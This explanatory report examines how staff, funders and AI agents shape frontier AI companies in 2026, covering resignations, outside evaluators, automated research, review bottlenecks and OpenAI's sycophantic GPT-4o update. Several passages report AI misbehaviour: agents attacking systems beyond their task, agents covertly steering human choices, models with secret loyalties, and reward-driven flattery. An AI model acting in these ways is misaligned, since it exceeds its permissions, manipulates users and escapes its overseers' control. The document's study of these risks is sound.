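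Six weeks later, on 8 September, Coxon announced his resignation. He had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, and accused them of caring more about beating each other than about safety. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). Rosenbacke and colleagues add that Hubinger, who has stayed at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%.

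On 12 September, Amodei published an essay arguing that companies must improve their models more slowly, and Altman agreed the same day. *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) treated this as a joint call for a slowdown. Elon Musk wrote that "Dario is right", and Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, supported the general direction but thought the details needed work.

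Coxon resigned four days before Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), but there is little evidence that the resignation prompted the essay. Amodei gives two other reasons in it. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors, and OpenAI's agents had attacked systems unrelated to their task. He had also signed the July letter, and he used its central phrase in his title. Coxon's resignation may have affected when Amodei published, or made it harder for Altman to disagree while so many people were paying attention. A chief executive would have little reason to admit either. Still, the Hugging Face incident is the best-supported explanation, because Amodei discusses it at length and it had alarmed people throughout the industry.

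Amodei proposed three steps. Each company would give outside evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would then seek a global agreement. He committed Anthropic to the first step immediately, but did not propose to stop training models.

At the end of September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord with the White House on internal controls and independent audits. In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball describes the accord as a continuation of self-regulation. In early December the companies agreed on dates. By 31 December each is to form a team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January they are to have minimum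 standards for those controls, and they aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. In *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, Stan (2026) notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

OpenAI has also begun to let in outside evaluators. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names them as Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside the company for four months to find out whether models try to undermine the controls on them. METR will look for bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far.

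This is less than the "employee-like access" Altman promised in September. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee who hasn't been approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the evaluators must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantial. They also can't publish what employees tell them unless OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently. Apollo is allowed to tell the public if OpenAI refuses to confirm something.

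OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of evaluation and that it expects to expand the relationships. Some caution is reasonable, since internal messages contain many secrets unrelated to safety. But outsiders learn which tests to ask about by talking with staff, so limiting those conversations removes much of the benefit of being on site.

The signatories' main request has still not been met. The accord's December deadlines cover audits and controls within each company. They do not limit how fast anyone may improve a model, and they do not create the international effort the signatories wanted.

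### Do all technical staff have the same power?

Senior researchers generally have more power than engineers. They help choose the research direction, their publications make them well known, and investors will back a company because a famous researcher is starting it. Of the first twenty people shown on the July letter's website, most were executives or senior researchers and none had "engineer" in their job title. The organisers presumably put the best-known names at the top, so these twenty are better evidence of who has public credibility than of who signed.

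Engineers have more immediate power than researchers. If a company's leading researchers stopped work, its existing models would keep running and bringing in money, but customers might notice within days if the engineers who maintain those models stopped. The nine engineers at Google delayed a feature by declining to build it, and one employee at xAI changed Grok's answers by editing a prompt. But most engineers are easier to replace than leading researchers, because a company can train more people to run a documented system and can't easily train someone to have the next important research idea. The few engineers who can keep a training run going across a hundred thousand chips are also hard to replace, and companies compete for them much as they do for researchers.

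Safety specialists have expertise in judging whether a release is dangerous, but they can usually only advise. Rosenbacke and colleagues ask who inside a company can stop the training or release of a system, rather than only recommend a delay. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can only recommend a delay. Hubinger can say publicly that Anthropic has no plan for superintelligence, but the company's published rules do not give him the authority to halt work until it has one.

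Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer comes closer to having a veto, but the post has always gone to a co-founder who was already influential. Other safety staff have to rely on real authority. A chief executive who releases a model against clear written advice will look reckless if something goes wrong, especially if many employees have read the advice, so a strong warning is probably hard to ignore. Most early warnings rest on uncertain evidence, which makes them easier to overrule.

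Rosenbacke and colleagues compare this with a Toyota factory, where any worker may pull a cord to stop production without being punished. They also suggest publishing how many decisions changed after somebody challenged them, which would help outsiders tell whether managers act on the advice they receive.

### Should staff have this power?

Technical staff often see signs of a problem before anyone else who might object, as OpenAI's engineers did before the Hugging Face incident came to light. Directors, investors and regulators mostly rely on what the company tells them. Staff who can ask awkward questions, warn outsiders or refuse to take part are therefore a useful check on executives, especially since outside shareholders at the leading companies can't remove them.

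On the other hand, nobody elected these employees, and the public can't dismiss them. Many of them own shares in the company whose power they are supposed to check, and many of OpenAI's staff were about to sell theirs when they overturned the board's decision in 2023. A defence official could fairly object to software engineers deciding what a democratic government's armed forces may do.

Even a request to slow down can serve the people who make it. Amodei argues that coordination would let companies do safety work without giving up their commercial advantage. A limit that applied to everyone might also make it harder for smaller companies to catch up, which would benefit employees with shares in the leading companies. The request can still be sincere, but outsiders shouldn't treat it as disinterested expert advice. Coxon's warning deserves more weight in one respect. He gave up stock options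 to make it, which is good evidence that he believed it, though he could still be wrong about the risk.

Staff who use their power openly, by refusing work, resigning or giving evidence to a regulator, are much easier to defend than those who interfere covertly, because other people can still judge their objection and reject it. If an engineer refuses to work on a weapon, the government is free to hire someone else, as it did after Project Maven, whereas an engineer who secretly changes a model imposes a personal decision on everyone who uses it.

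Resignation has a downside for safety, however. Each worried researcher who leaves makes the remaining staff slightly less worried on average, and loses the access that made their warnings credible. Hiring may also weaken the technical staff's collective voice, because sales jobs make up a growing share of the companies' open roles.

A company could use its staff's knowledge without giving them the final say. It could let a small number of safety specialists halt a training run or release for a few days, protect them from punishment for doing so in good faith, and require the board to decide promptly whether work should resume. Some halts would be unnecessary, but losing a few days would usually matter little to a company that spends months training a model.

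## What changes when AI agents do the technical work?

Technical staff have power mainly because a company can't build a frontier model without them. This is becoming less true for some jobs. AI agents now write most of Anthropic's code, and OpenAI's researchers give agents tasks that would take a person most of a day. People still make the important decisions, but companies may need fewer people to carry them out.

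### How much have agents taken over?

*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that as of November 2026 Claude wrote more than 90% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase. Earlier in the year the figure was about 80%, judging by The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Both figures count merged code that Claude wrote, even if an engineer decided what the program should do, rejected two bad versions and approved the third.

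Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* is a better guide to who directs the work. It reports results for August 2026 on a six-level scale, from no AI involvement (level 0) to full autonomy (level 5).

| Level | What agents do | What people do | Share of Anthropic's AI research and development |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, full autonomy | Everything | Nothing | None |
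| 4, "AI leads" | Most of a task, from a broad request | Supervise, correct and approve | 26% |
| 3, "AI collaborates" | Large pieces, under close direction | Make the choices and join the pieces together | More than 64% |
| 0 to 2 | Nothing, or a smaller part | Most of the work | Less than 10% |

In February, Claude led less than 1% of Anthropic's internal AI research and development. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains how Anthropic made the estimate. The company took about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate Claude grader chose the level.

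Claude was therefore judging its own contribution, although Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators monitor these figures. The jump from under 1% to 26% may also make the change in daily work look bigger than it was. A task moves from level 3 to level 4 when people stop directing it closely, and many tasks could have reached that point within a few months after Claude had been getting better at them gradually for much longer.

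OpenAI estimates that in October agents completed 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours without help, up from 23% in March, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). For tasks of four to eight hours, the estimated rate rose from 13% to 35%. By the same estimates, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users.

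OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an earlier report from September, describes how the company made such estimates. An AI classifier judged whether each task had succeeded, and OpenAI excluded tasks with uncertain outcomes. Researchers choose which tasks to delegate, which makes the trend harder to interpret. The success rate could rise because researchers have learned what agents do badly and stopped delegating it. The rate could also understate the agents' improvement if researchers give better agents harder work.

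The two companies' figures aren't comparable because one measures autonomy and the other measures success. OpenAI sorts its tasks using a list from Epoch AI, which hopes a shared vocabulary will help standardise such information.

### Can agents choose the right experiment?

Writing code and monitoring training runs mostly involve carrying out someone else's plan. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests something closer to a researcher's judgement. It defines research taste as the ability to pick interesting problems, design experiments and interpret the results, and tests the last two. An AI model receives a research problem, chooses an experiment, studies the result and chooses the next one. The same coding agent runs the experiments for every model, so being a better programmer doesn't give a model an advantage.

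The test measures taste by how much computing power the experiments use. A model that matches an expert's score with half the computing power counts as having twice the expert's taste. Jaffe and Sherburn tested 20 models released between 2023 and 2026 on eight problems, and compared them with the best human attempt at each.

In an earlier post, METR (2026) complained that most tests of AI research ability report no human score and use problems unlike those at frontier companies. *TasteVal* reports human scores and was designed to resemble frontier work. But Jaffe and Sherburn recruited only 24 experts, about three for each problem, and the best of three people is a much lower standard than the best researcher at OpenAI. Jaffe and Sherburn also supplied the problems, so a model could do well by choosing good experiments without being able to judge which problems are worth a year's work.

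Anthropic has tested Claude on decisions at difficult points in the company's own research projects. Claude matched the human researcher's judgement about what to do next 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026, The Next Web reports.

Overall progress has sped up less than one might expect from agents' share of the work. According to a summary by Globaia, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up. It also found that agents could not yet make highly significant contributions on their own to the most important parts of training.

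Experts disagree about what comes next. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns that new data may not settle the argument, because the two sides start from different assumptions about how AI research works. Someone who thinks progress depends mainly on good ideas will read a high score on *TasteVal* differently from someone who thinks it depends mainly on chips. OpenAI is aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that AI could soon design its own successor without people, but that this is not inevitable.

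### Doing, checking and deciding

Pistillo and colleagues at Apollo Research divide the work that companies are delegating into execution, review and decision-making. They divide decision-making into setting the direction of research and authorising steps that would be costly or hard to reverse.

| Part of the work | Examples | Who does it in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Execution | Writing code, filtering data, scoring answers during post-training | Mostly agents |
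| Review | Checking plans and results, looking for harmful behaviour | Agents first, then people for a small selection |
| Setting direction | Choosing research questions and experiments | Mostly people, though agents designed every experiment in one Anthropic project |
| Authorisation | Approving a large training run or a release | People, usually senior ones |

The same division appears outside the laboratories. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions with its coding agent. In a typical session, the person decided most of what to do and Claude decided most of how to do it.

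Review becomes the slow step because agents speed up everything around it. Suppose a project needs eight days of execution and two days of human review. If agents make the execution ten times faster, the project takes 2.8 days instead of ten, and review accounts for 71% of that time. Even infinitely fast agents could not get the project below two days, a fivefold speedup, because the review would remain. But if the company kept the first set of agents and halved the review time, the project would take 1.8 days. Engineers know this as Amdahl's law, and Pistillo and colleagues use it to explain why every remaining human step becomes more tempting to remove.

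Anthropic estimates that Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for human input. One person can run several sessions at once, so the waiting is less wasteful than it sounds, but it does show that people's attention is now scarcer than agents' time. At OpenAI, agents did 3.1 workdays of work for each human workday in mid-August and 5.7 by November.

AI agents can produce far more text than people can read. OpenAI used about 10,000 agents for 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the mathematics of fluids. Pistillo and colleagues estimate that one person would need 3,500 to 4,500 years to read what the agents wrote. Nobody had to read it all, because a computer could check the final proof. Most research decisions can't be checked this way. If an agent reports that a new training method makes a model safer, somebody has to ask whether the test was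 fair and what the agent left out, which can take nearly as long as doing the experiment.

An agent that succeeds 46% of the time also creates a lot of checking, because someone has to find out which attempts succeeded. Scientists in other fields have the same difficulty. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) surveyed over 600 scientists, who reported a larger backlog of untested hypotheses and substantial demand for ways to verify AI's output.

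AI companies have responded by giving agents much of the reviewing too. Less than 0.01% of agents' activity reaches a human safety reviewer at Anthropic or OpenAI, according to Pistillo and colleagues. The people in charge need good reason to believe that they see the cases that matter, though a small share is not alarming in itself, since a bank's staff don't inspect every card payment either.

Humans may lose real authority even if they make the final decisions. In one trial that the Apollo researchers cite, AI agents had covert instructions to favour one option, and the people they were assisting chose that option 86% of the time. If a safety team approves whatever its agents recommend, the team keeps its formal authority, but much of the real authority belongs to whoever trained or instructed the agents, or to nobody if the agents' behaviour came from a training mistake.

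### What happens to engineers?

Engineers probably have the most to lose, because execution is a large part of their work. Several OpenAI teams used to hold office hours where researchers could get help with broken experiments. OpenAI reports that attendance has fallen in 2026 and that one team has stopped holding them, because coding agents are good at this kind of troubleshooting. Those engineers can do other work, but their colleagues no longer depend on them in the same way.

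A threat to resign also becomes weaker if agents can keep the systems running. In 2023 OpenAI's board risked losing nearly everyone who understood the company's software. A future board might operate with a small group of loyal engineers and many thousands of agents, at least until it could hire replacements.

The engineers who remain may each have more power. If one person supervises work that used to need twenty people, that person's mistakes, absence or objections matter more. The 25% success rate for serving code suggests that companies still badly need people who understand their core systems. So the profession will probably shrink, leaving some engineers in a stronger position than before and many in a weaker one. Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its own engineers and researchers in August 2025 and found both hope and concern about how AI was changing their work. Agents have become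 much more capable since then.

Supervising AI agents doesn't always improve an engineer's position, because an engineer who approves fifty changes a day takes responsibility for code they may barely have read. One company has already admitted that its teams may accept code changes they don't fully understand.

### What happens to researchers?

For now, good judgement becomes more valuable when agents do the technical work. When every experiment took a week of programming, a researcher with excellent ideas could test only a few of them. Agents can now do the programming, so the limit is increasingly computing power, and a person who chooses experiments twice as well gets twice as much from the same chips. Anthropic's study of coding sessions also suggests this, because Claude did more work per instruction for people who knew more about the subject.

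Claude is getting better at choosing the next step, which suggests that this advantage may not last for researchers whose main skill is designing experiments on problems someone else has chosen. Researchers who choose the problems are safer. OpenAI found that high-level planning made up a minimal fraction of what its agents wrote, and people there still set the research priorities and judge which results to pursue. That could be because agents are bad at planning or because researchers prefer to keep the most interesting part of the job. Such a preference would not protect them for long from a competitor that delegated planning to agents.

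Junior researchers have usually learned judgement by running experiments and finding out why some failed. If agents run the experiments instead, a company may spend less on beginners now but find in five years that it has few people who can tell whether the agents' work is any good.

### What happens to those who pay?

Companies have always been able to buy chips faster than they can hire skilled people. Agents let a company turn computing power into labour, so whoever controls the computing power needs to persuade fewer people. By mid-August the median researcher at OpenAI used more than $600 of AI a day at list prices, or more than $150,000 over 250 working days. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that by November the heaviest users were running up as much as $23,000 a day.

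Computing power is also easier to redirect than a team of specialists. A researcher who has spent years on one approach may resign if told to abandon it. When OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model in August, the number of chips devoted to that class of model fell by 59% in a week, and increased work on other models made up for about 85% of the drop.

AI agents don't help all funders equally. The best agents run on models that the leading companies own and often use internally before anyone else can, so an outsider with a billion dollars can't buy the same labour. Those who control all of the model, the chips and the company's decisions, such as Alphabet's management, gain the most. Elon Musk has the chips and the authority at xAI, but its model is behind its competitors', so agents built on it are a poor substitute for the researchers he lost.

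OpenAI expects that computing power may limit progress more as other obstacles shrink, which would also strengthen the cloud companies Amazon and Google in negotiations with Anthropic. Ordinary shareholders may earn more if salaries become a smaller part of costs, but they get no new say in what the company does.

Agents could also reduce the disadvantage of funders and directors who lack technical knowledge. A director could ask an agent to check raw test results for anything the executives' summary omitted. The director would need access to those results, though, and preferably an agent that the company itself had not built.

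### If nobody is left to refuse

A leader who wants something improper done normally needs other people to do it. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought, argues that advanced AI could remove this obstacle. Its main concern is a small group seizing control of a country. Such groups have needed soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom might refuse or warn others. If AI systems loyal to one leader can do those jobs, the leader no longer needs human supporters. The paper also warns that the head of an AI project could secretly build such loyalty into models that other institutions later use.

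The argument applies on a smaller scale inside an AI company. Suppose a chief executive wants a chatbot to secretly favour the company's political allies. If the job needs 20 people, and each independently has a 10% chance of refusing and exposing the plan, the chance that at least one does so is 88%. With agents doing most of the work, the job might need only three people, and the chance falls to 27%. The chief executive would choose the three most loyal people, so the chance would probably be lower still.

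Staff refusal has arguably never been a strong check on lawful policies that people disagree about. When Google's employees made it give up a military contract, other contractors carried on the work. Employees can be a stronger check on serious crimes, because one person who takes evidence to the police or a regulator can stop a plan even if many colleagues would have accepted it.

A better reply is that AI can refuse too. Claude's constitution notes that illegitimate seizures of power have needed many people's cooperation, and asks Claude to refuse to help, as those people could, even if the request comes from Anthropic. An agent has no salary or unvested shares to lose, and if the training works, every copy of it will refuse. But while an employer can dismiss an engineer who objects but can't remove the objection, people with access to a model's training can remove its refusal, or keep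 a version that never had it. Refusal by AI is therefore only as reliable as the checks on those who train it, which is why Davidson and his co-authors want audits for secret loyalties as well as rules about what AI may help with.

People outside the company can also restrain it. Suppliers can withhold chips, customers can leave, and courts can issue orders. Automation leaves these checks in place, but most depend on someone finding out what the company is doing, and that person has often been an employee.

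Finally, staff can use their power against legitimate authority. OpenAI's employees forced the board to reverse a decision it had the legal right to make. Agents that followed the instructions of whoever lawfully ran the company would have made it easier for the directors to replace Sam Altman. Such agents might one day help Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust in the same way. If a chief executive defies the board, automation will help whichever side can actually instruct the agents, so companies should settle who that is before a dispute arises.

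None of these replies refutes the argument, but the danger it describes is still growing and has not fully arrived. Anthropic and OpenAI still employ thousands of people, who make most of the important decisions. The most useful precaution is to keep several people, with different bosses, involved in the few decisions where a refusal would matter, such as whether to change what a model is trained to do, turn off its safeguards or release it. Anthropic is considering a rule that people must approve certain decisions as agents take on more of the work, but Pistillo and colleagues note that the company has not yet said which decisions.

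## How do these roles affect what gets built?

AI agents are taking over much of the technical work, but people still choose its purpose. A company might build coding tools because its investors want revenue, because its researchers enjoy the problem, or because a competitor has already built one. Only some of these reasons depend on who owns the company.

### Five explanations

| Explanation | What it predicts |
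|---|---|
| Funders need returns | Companies drop work that doesn't pay, and new funders or terms change their direction |
| Researchers follow their interests | Companies with similar researchers make similar choices, even if their funders differ |
| Engineers build what works at scale | Companies concentrate on problems where more computing power reliably helps |
| Users get what they want | Products follow usage and sales, and companies reverse unpopular changes |
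| Competition leaves little choice | Companies become more alike, and the same owner changes policy when a rival pulls ahead |

Different roles can shape what gets built at different stages. O'Brien (2026) points out in *Could anything but profit steer AI* that Musk and Altman agreed on little at their trial except that AI needed enormous amounts of money. The idea of spending so much came from the researchers. According to the radio station AM 870 The Answer, Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, recalled that OpenAI had asked for more data and computing power, and that most people at Microsoft were very sceptical of its claims. Microsoft's money then gave OpenAI a stronger reason to sell products.

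Coding tools are poor evidence for any one explanation, because all five predict them. Businesses pay well for them, researchers use them every day, and a computer can check whether a program works, which makes coding unusually suitable for reinforcement learning. Cases where the explanations make different predictions are more useful. If a company changes its policy while its owner stays the same, something else probably caused the change. If users like a model that staff distrust, the release decision shows whose opinion counted for more.

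### What do companies' researchers study?

Industry produces more than 90% of notable AI models, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. Universities can't match industry's spending. In 2021 the US government gave universities $1.5 billion for non-defence AI research, about what Google spent on DeepMind alone (Chesterman and Loy, *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

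About 70% of new AI PhDs go into industry, compared with about 20% two decades ago, according to *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025). This trend may be reversing. The number of new AI PhDs in the US and Canada rose by 22% between 2022 and 2024, and the additional graduates went into academia, according to the summary in Business Data Solutions' *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026 (9th edition)* (2026).

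Company researchers study somewhat different things from academics. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) draws on 9,439 papers on generative AI from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and six leading US universities, dated January 2020 to March 2025. It divides the credit for each paper among that paper's authors, so a paper with two OpenAI authors out of four counts as half an OpenAI paper. By this count, the companies produced 1,527 papers and the universities 3,578, but the companies' papers averaged 78 citations and the universities' 22.

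The companies' safety research was mostly about aligning and testing models before release, while universities did much more of the influential work on bias. Strauss and colleagues also searched titles and abstracts for words related to risks that arise in everyday use. The table shows some of their counts as shares of each group's papers.

| Subject | Share of university papers | Share of company papers |
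|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 1.5% | 0.6% |
| Misinformation | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| Factual and coding errors | 0.8% | 1.6% |
| Persuasion, flattery, addiction and models that exploit flaws in their scoring | 0.4% | 0.4% |

Commercial interest probably explains some of this. Customers complain about wrong answers and broken code, and companies published proportionally twice as much about these problems. But universities neglected persuasion and flattery just as much, even though they weren't selling chatbots. Companies may have had no reason to study these subjects, and academics may have been unable to because they can't see companies' conversation logs. The numbers are also small (the companies' 0.4% is six papers) and exclude unpublished company research.

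Strauss and colleagues blame researchers' beliefs as well as profit. Many alignment researchers think the greatest danger will come from powerful future models that act on their own, so they study the model itself more than its effects on today's users. A company that wants to avoid awkward findings and a researcher who worries about superintelligence may choose the same project, so counting papers can't show how much each cause matters.

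Google DeepMind's publications fell steeply between 2023 and 2024. Strauss and colleagues suggest that it may have withheld research for competitive reasons, and that it was also changing from a pure research laboratory into the developer of the Gemini product. Competition with OpenAI is a plausible reason for both changes. Alphabet had already owned DeepMind for years, so a change of owner does not plausibly explain them.

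Researchers disagree about whether industry's dominance has made the field narrower. *Towards Industrial Convergence* (2025) cites several studies that found AI research narrowed as industry expanded. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) found that papers funded by large technology companies are more insular and more biased towards recent work. But *Quantifying the Knowledge Proximity Between Academic and Industry Research* (2026) summarises a study of hundreds of thousands of conference papers, which found that industry teams were more likely to produce disruptive work. Research could be both narrower and more disruptive if companies pursue fewer subjects but make larger advances in them.

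### Where does the computing power go?

A company's use of its chips is more reliable evidence of its priorities than its public statements, but few companies publish data on it. The best estimates come from Epoch AI, which combines company filings, press reports and its own models.

| Company and period | Research and development | Final training runs, as a share of research and development | Serving customers |
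|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | About $5 billion | 10% | A smaller share than in 2025 |
| OpenAI, 2025 | About half of computing power | Unknown | About half |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | Unknown | $2.7 billion |
| MiniMax, year to September 2025 | $141 million | 23% | Not estimated |
| Z.ai, year to June 2025 | $216 million | 12% | Not estimated |

The figures for OpenAI's 2025 split come from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Anthropic's are less certain because Epoch AI derived them from projections that The Information reported shortly before the end of the year. Those projections imply that about 60% of Anthropic's computing spending went to research and development.

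A final training run produces the model that a company releases. Denain and Wu (2026) estimated what such runs cost at OpenAI and two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*. Most of the research budget went to other work, such as testing ideas, generating training data and building models that the companies never released. Researchers shape most of these smaller experiments, so the split suggests that they have a lot of real authority over what a company learns to build. The estimates measure money rather than calculations, and experiments often leave chips idle, so final runs probably account for a larger share of the computing than of the spending.

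Customer demand also limits research, because a chip being used to answer users' questions can't run an experiment at the same time. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* notes that a company may be unable to move the chips that serve its users to research if a cloud partner operates them. Even a lab with a wealthy parent company can face this limit. Google DeepMind can't use many of Google's chips because Google rents them out or gives them to other parts of the business, as Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) explains.

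Customers also now pay for much of what funders used to cover. In the first half of 2025, Anthropic spent $2.3 billion on computing and infrastructure, nearly twice its revenue of $1.2 billion. A year later it spent $8.9 billion, against revenue of $16.3 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Anthropic still needs funders to expand, but by 2026 its customers could pay for the computers it was already using. This should make it more responsive to those customers and less dependent on any one investor.

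### What happened to OpenAI's 20% promise?

None of these estimates shows how much computing power goes to safety research. In July 2023, however, OpenAI promised "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to Superalignment, a new team that would look for ways to control superintelligence. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, a senior safety researcher, led the team.

*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites half a dozen people familiar with the team's work who said it never received anything close to 20%. The team had to rely on OpenAI's ordinary quarterly budgets, and executives routinely refused its requests for extra chips between budgets. Bob McGrew, the vice-president of research, told the team about the refusals. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, and others took part in the decisions.

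The promise was vague. One source said the team never learned whether it would get 20% every year, 5% a year, or very little for three years and most of the total in the fourth. Under the last schedule, OpenAI had not yet broken its promise in May 2024. But it disbanded the team of about 25 people that month, so the team could not receive the rest later.

Keeping the promise would also have become easier over time, because it covered only a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had computing power equal to about 103,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips at the end of 2023. A fifth of that is roughly 20,600 chips, which would have been 5% of OpenAI's capacity a year later and just over 1% at the end of 2025. The share would be larger if "secured" included chips ordered but not received. Safety research competed most directly with OpenAI's other work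 in the first year, and after a year or two OpenAI could probably have kept its promise without much sacrifice.

Five of Kahn's sources said that the shortage got worse after the boardroom crisis of November 2023. Sutskever never returned to work, so the team lost the one leader with enough influence to argue for its share. Another source said the shortage had existed from the beginning. These accounts are compatible, but they differ on how much the crisis mattered. All the sources were anonymous, and people close to a research team may be inclined to think it deserved more chips. But Leike said publicly that his team had struggled for computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

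No investor is known to have asked OpenAI to refuse the team's requests for chips. The known decision-makers ran research and technology, so the dispute was among technical people. Funders may still have influenced the decision indirectly, because OpenAI needed successful products to justify their investment. The case also weakens the idea that researchers steer a company as a group, since they disagreed over whether to use the chips for safety work or the next model.

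Goldman (2024) reported that OpenAI moved the team's members into its wider research organisation. Holmes, in *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, saw a case for this but thought critics had good reason to be sceptical. Safety researchers who work beside the people training a model can test their ideas on it sooner, but they lose a leader whose main job is to request chips for their work. Altman and Greg Brockman defended OpenAI's approach by calling for a tight feedback loop and rigorous testing, an emphasis that favours work on models under development over methods for controlling much more capable ones.

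### Why did OpenAI release a flattering model?

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that made it flatter users and agree with them far too readily. The model also validated people's doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI explained the mistake in unusual detail in OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). (Sycophancy is the usual term for a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear.)

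The flattery came partly from a reward signal OpenAI had added, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, so this signal rewarded agreement. OpenAI thinks the new signal and several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery.

The goal behind the update dated back to early 2023, when Nick Turley, who later became head of ChatGPT, helped introduce measurements of how often people used the chatbot. Some colleagues objected that usage was beside the point, Turley told Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) of the New York Times for *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. By April 2025, when he oversaw the update, the rate at which people returned each day or week had become an important measure of success.

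OpenAI tested several versions of ChatGPT on a small number of users. The users preferred one called HH internally and were more likely to return to it daily, according to four employees. But HH seemed wrong to the Model Behavior team, which was responsible for ChatGPT's tone. OpenAI had no formal test for sycophancy that could settle the matter, although Anthropic had developed one in 2022. OpenAI released HH because of the favourable user results and later described that decision as "the wrong call".

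The accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI wrote that its testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some felt the model was "slightly" off. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that Model Behavior had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI had an interest in making the warning sound vague, while employees may remember it as clearer than it was. Neither account identifies who made the final decision, though Turley oversaw the update and Altman announced it.

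OpenAI had known about the wider risk for some time. Its safety report for GPT-4o, released in August 2024, included a 300-word section on treating the model as human and relying on it emotionally, according to *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026). That autumn, OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology also ran a month-long study of 981 people. Those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This doesn't prove that heavy use caused the harm, because lonely people may use a chatbot more. But it should have made OpenAI wary of treating frequent use as a sign that a model was good for people.

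User demand explains the release of HH, a version of GPT-4o, only if one accepts OpenAI's way of measuring demand. Users liked HH in small-scale tests, but many mocked it after its general release. OpenAI then went back to the March version because an older one would have lost improvements in mathematics, science and coding, although Altman described the March version as too sycophantic as well. In August, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with the less flattering GPT-5, and many users complained that they had lost a companion. Altman quickly brought GPT-4o back for paying customers, according to *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026).

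In October, Turley told staff that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the safer model was not connecting with users. A linked memo set a target of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. OpenAI had already promised to let staff block a release over a model's personality even if user tests looked good. That was a sensible change, but the new target gave the same staff a reason not to block releases.

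No funder is reported to have given OpenAI a direct instruction in this case, so competition and users' immediate preferences explain it better. OpenAI's need for money probably increased the influence of both. Its leaders could have chosen a different measure, such as whether people felt better after a month of using ChatGPT, and might then have released a different model to the same users.

### Do companies with different owners choose differently?

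The comparison below covers three product choices. Releasing a model openly here means publishing its weights so that anyone can run it.

| Company | Coding products | Companion features | Open release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Code, a major source of growth | No dedicated companion | Keeps Claude's weights private |
| OpenAI | Codex | Choice of personalities; announced plans for erotic conversations in 2025 | Two smaller models in 2025; leading models closed |
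| Google DeepMind | Coding tools built on Gemini | Google licensed technology from Character.ai, a companion company, in 2024 | Smaller Gemma models; Gemini closed |
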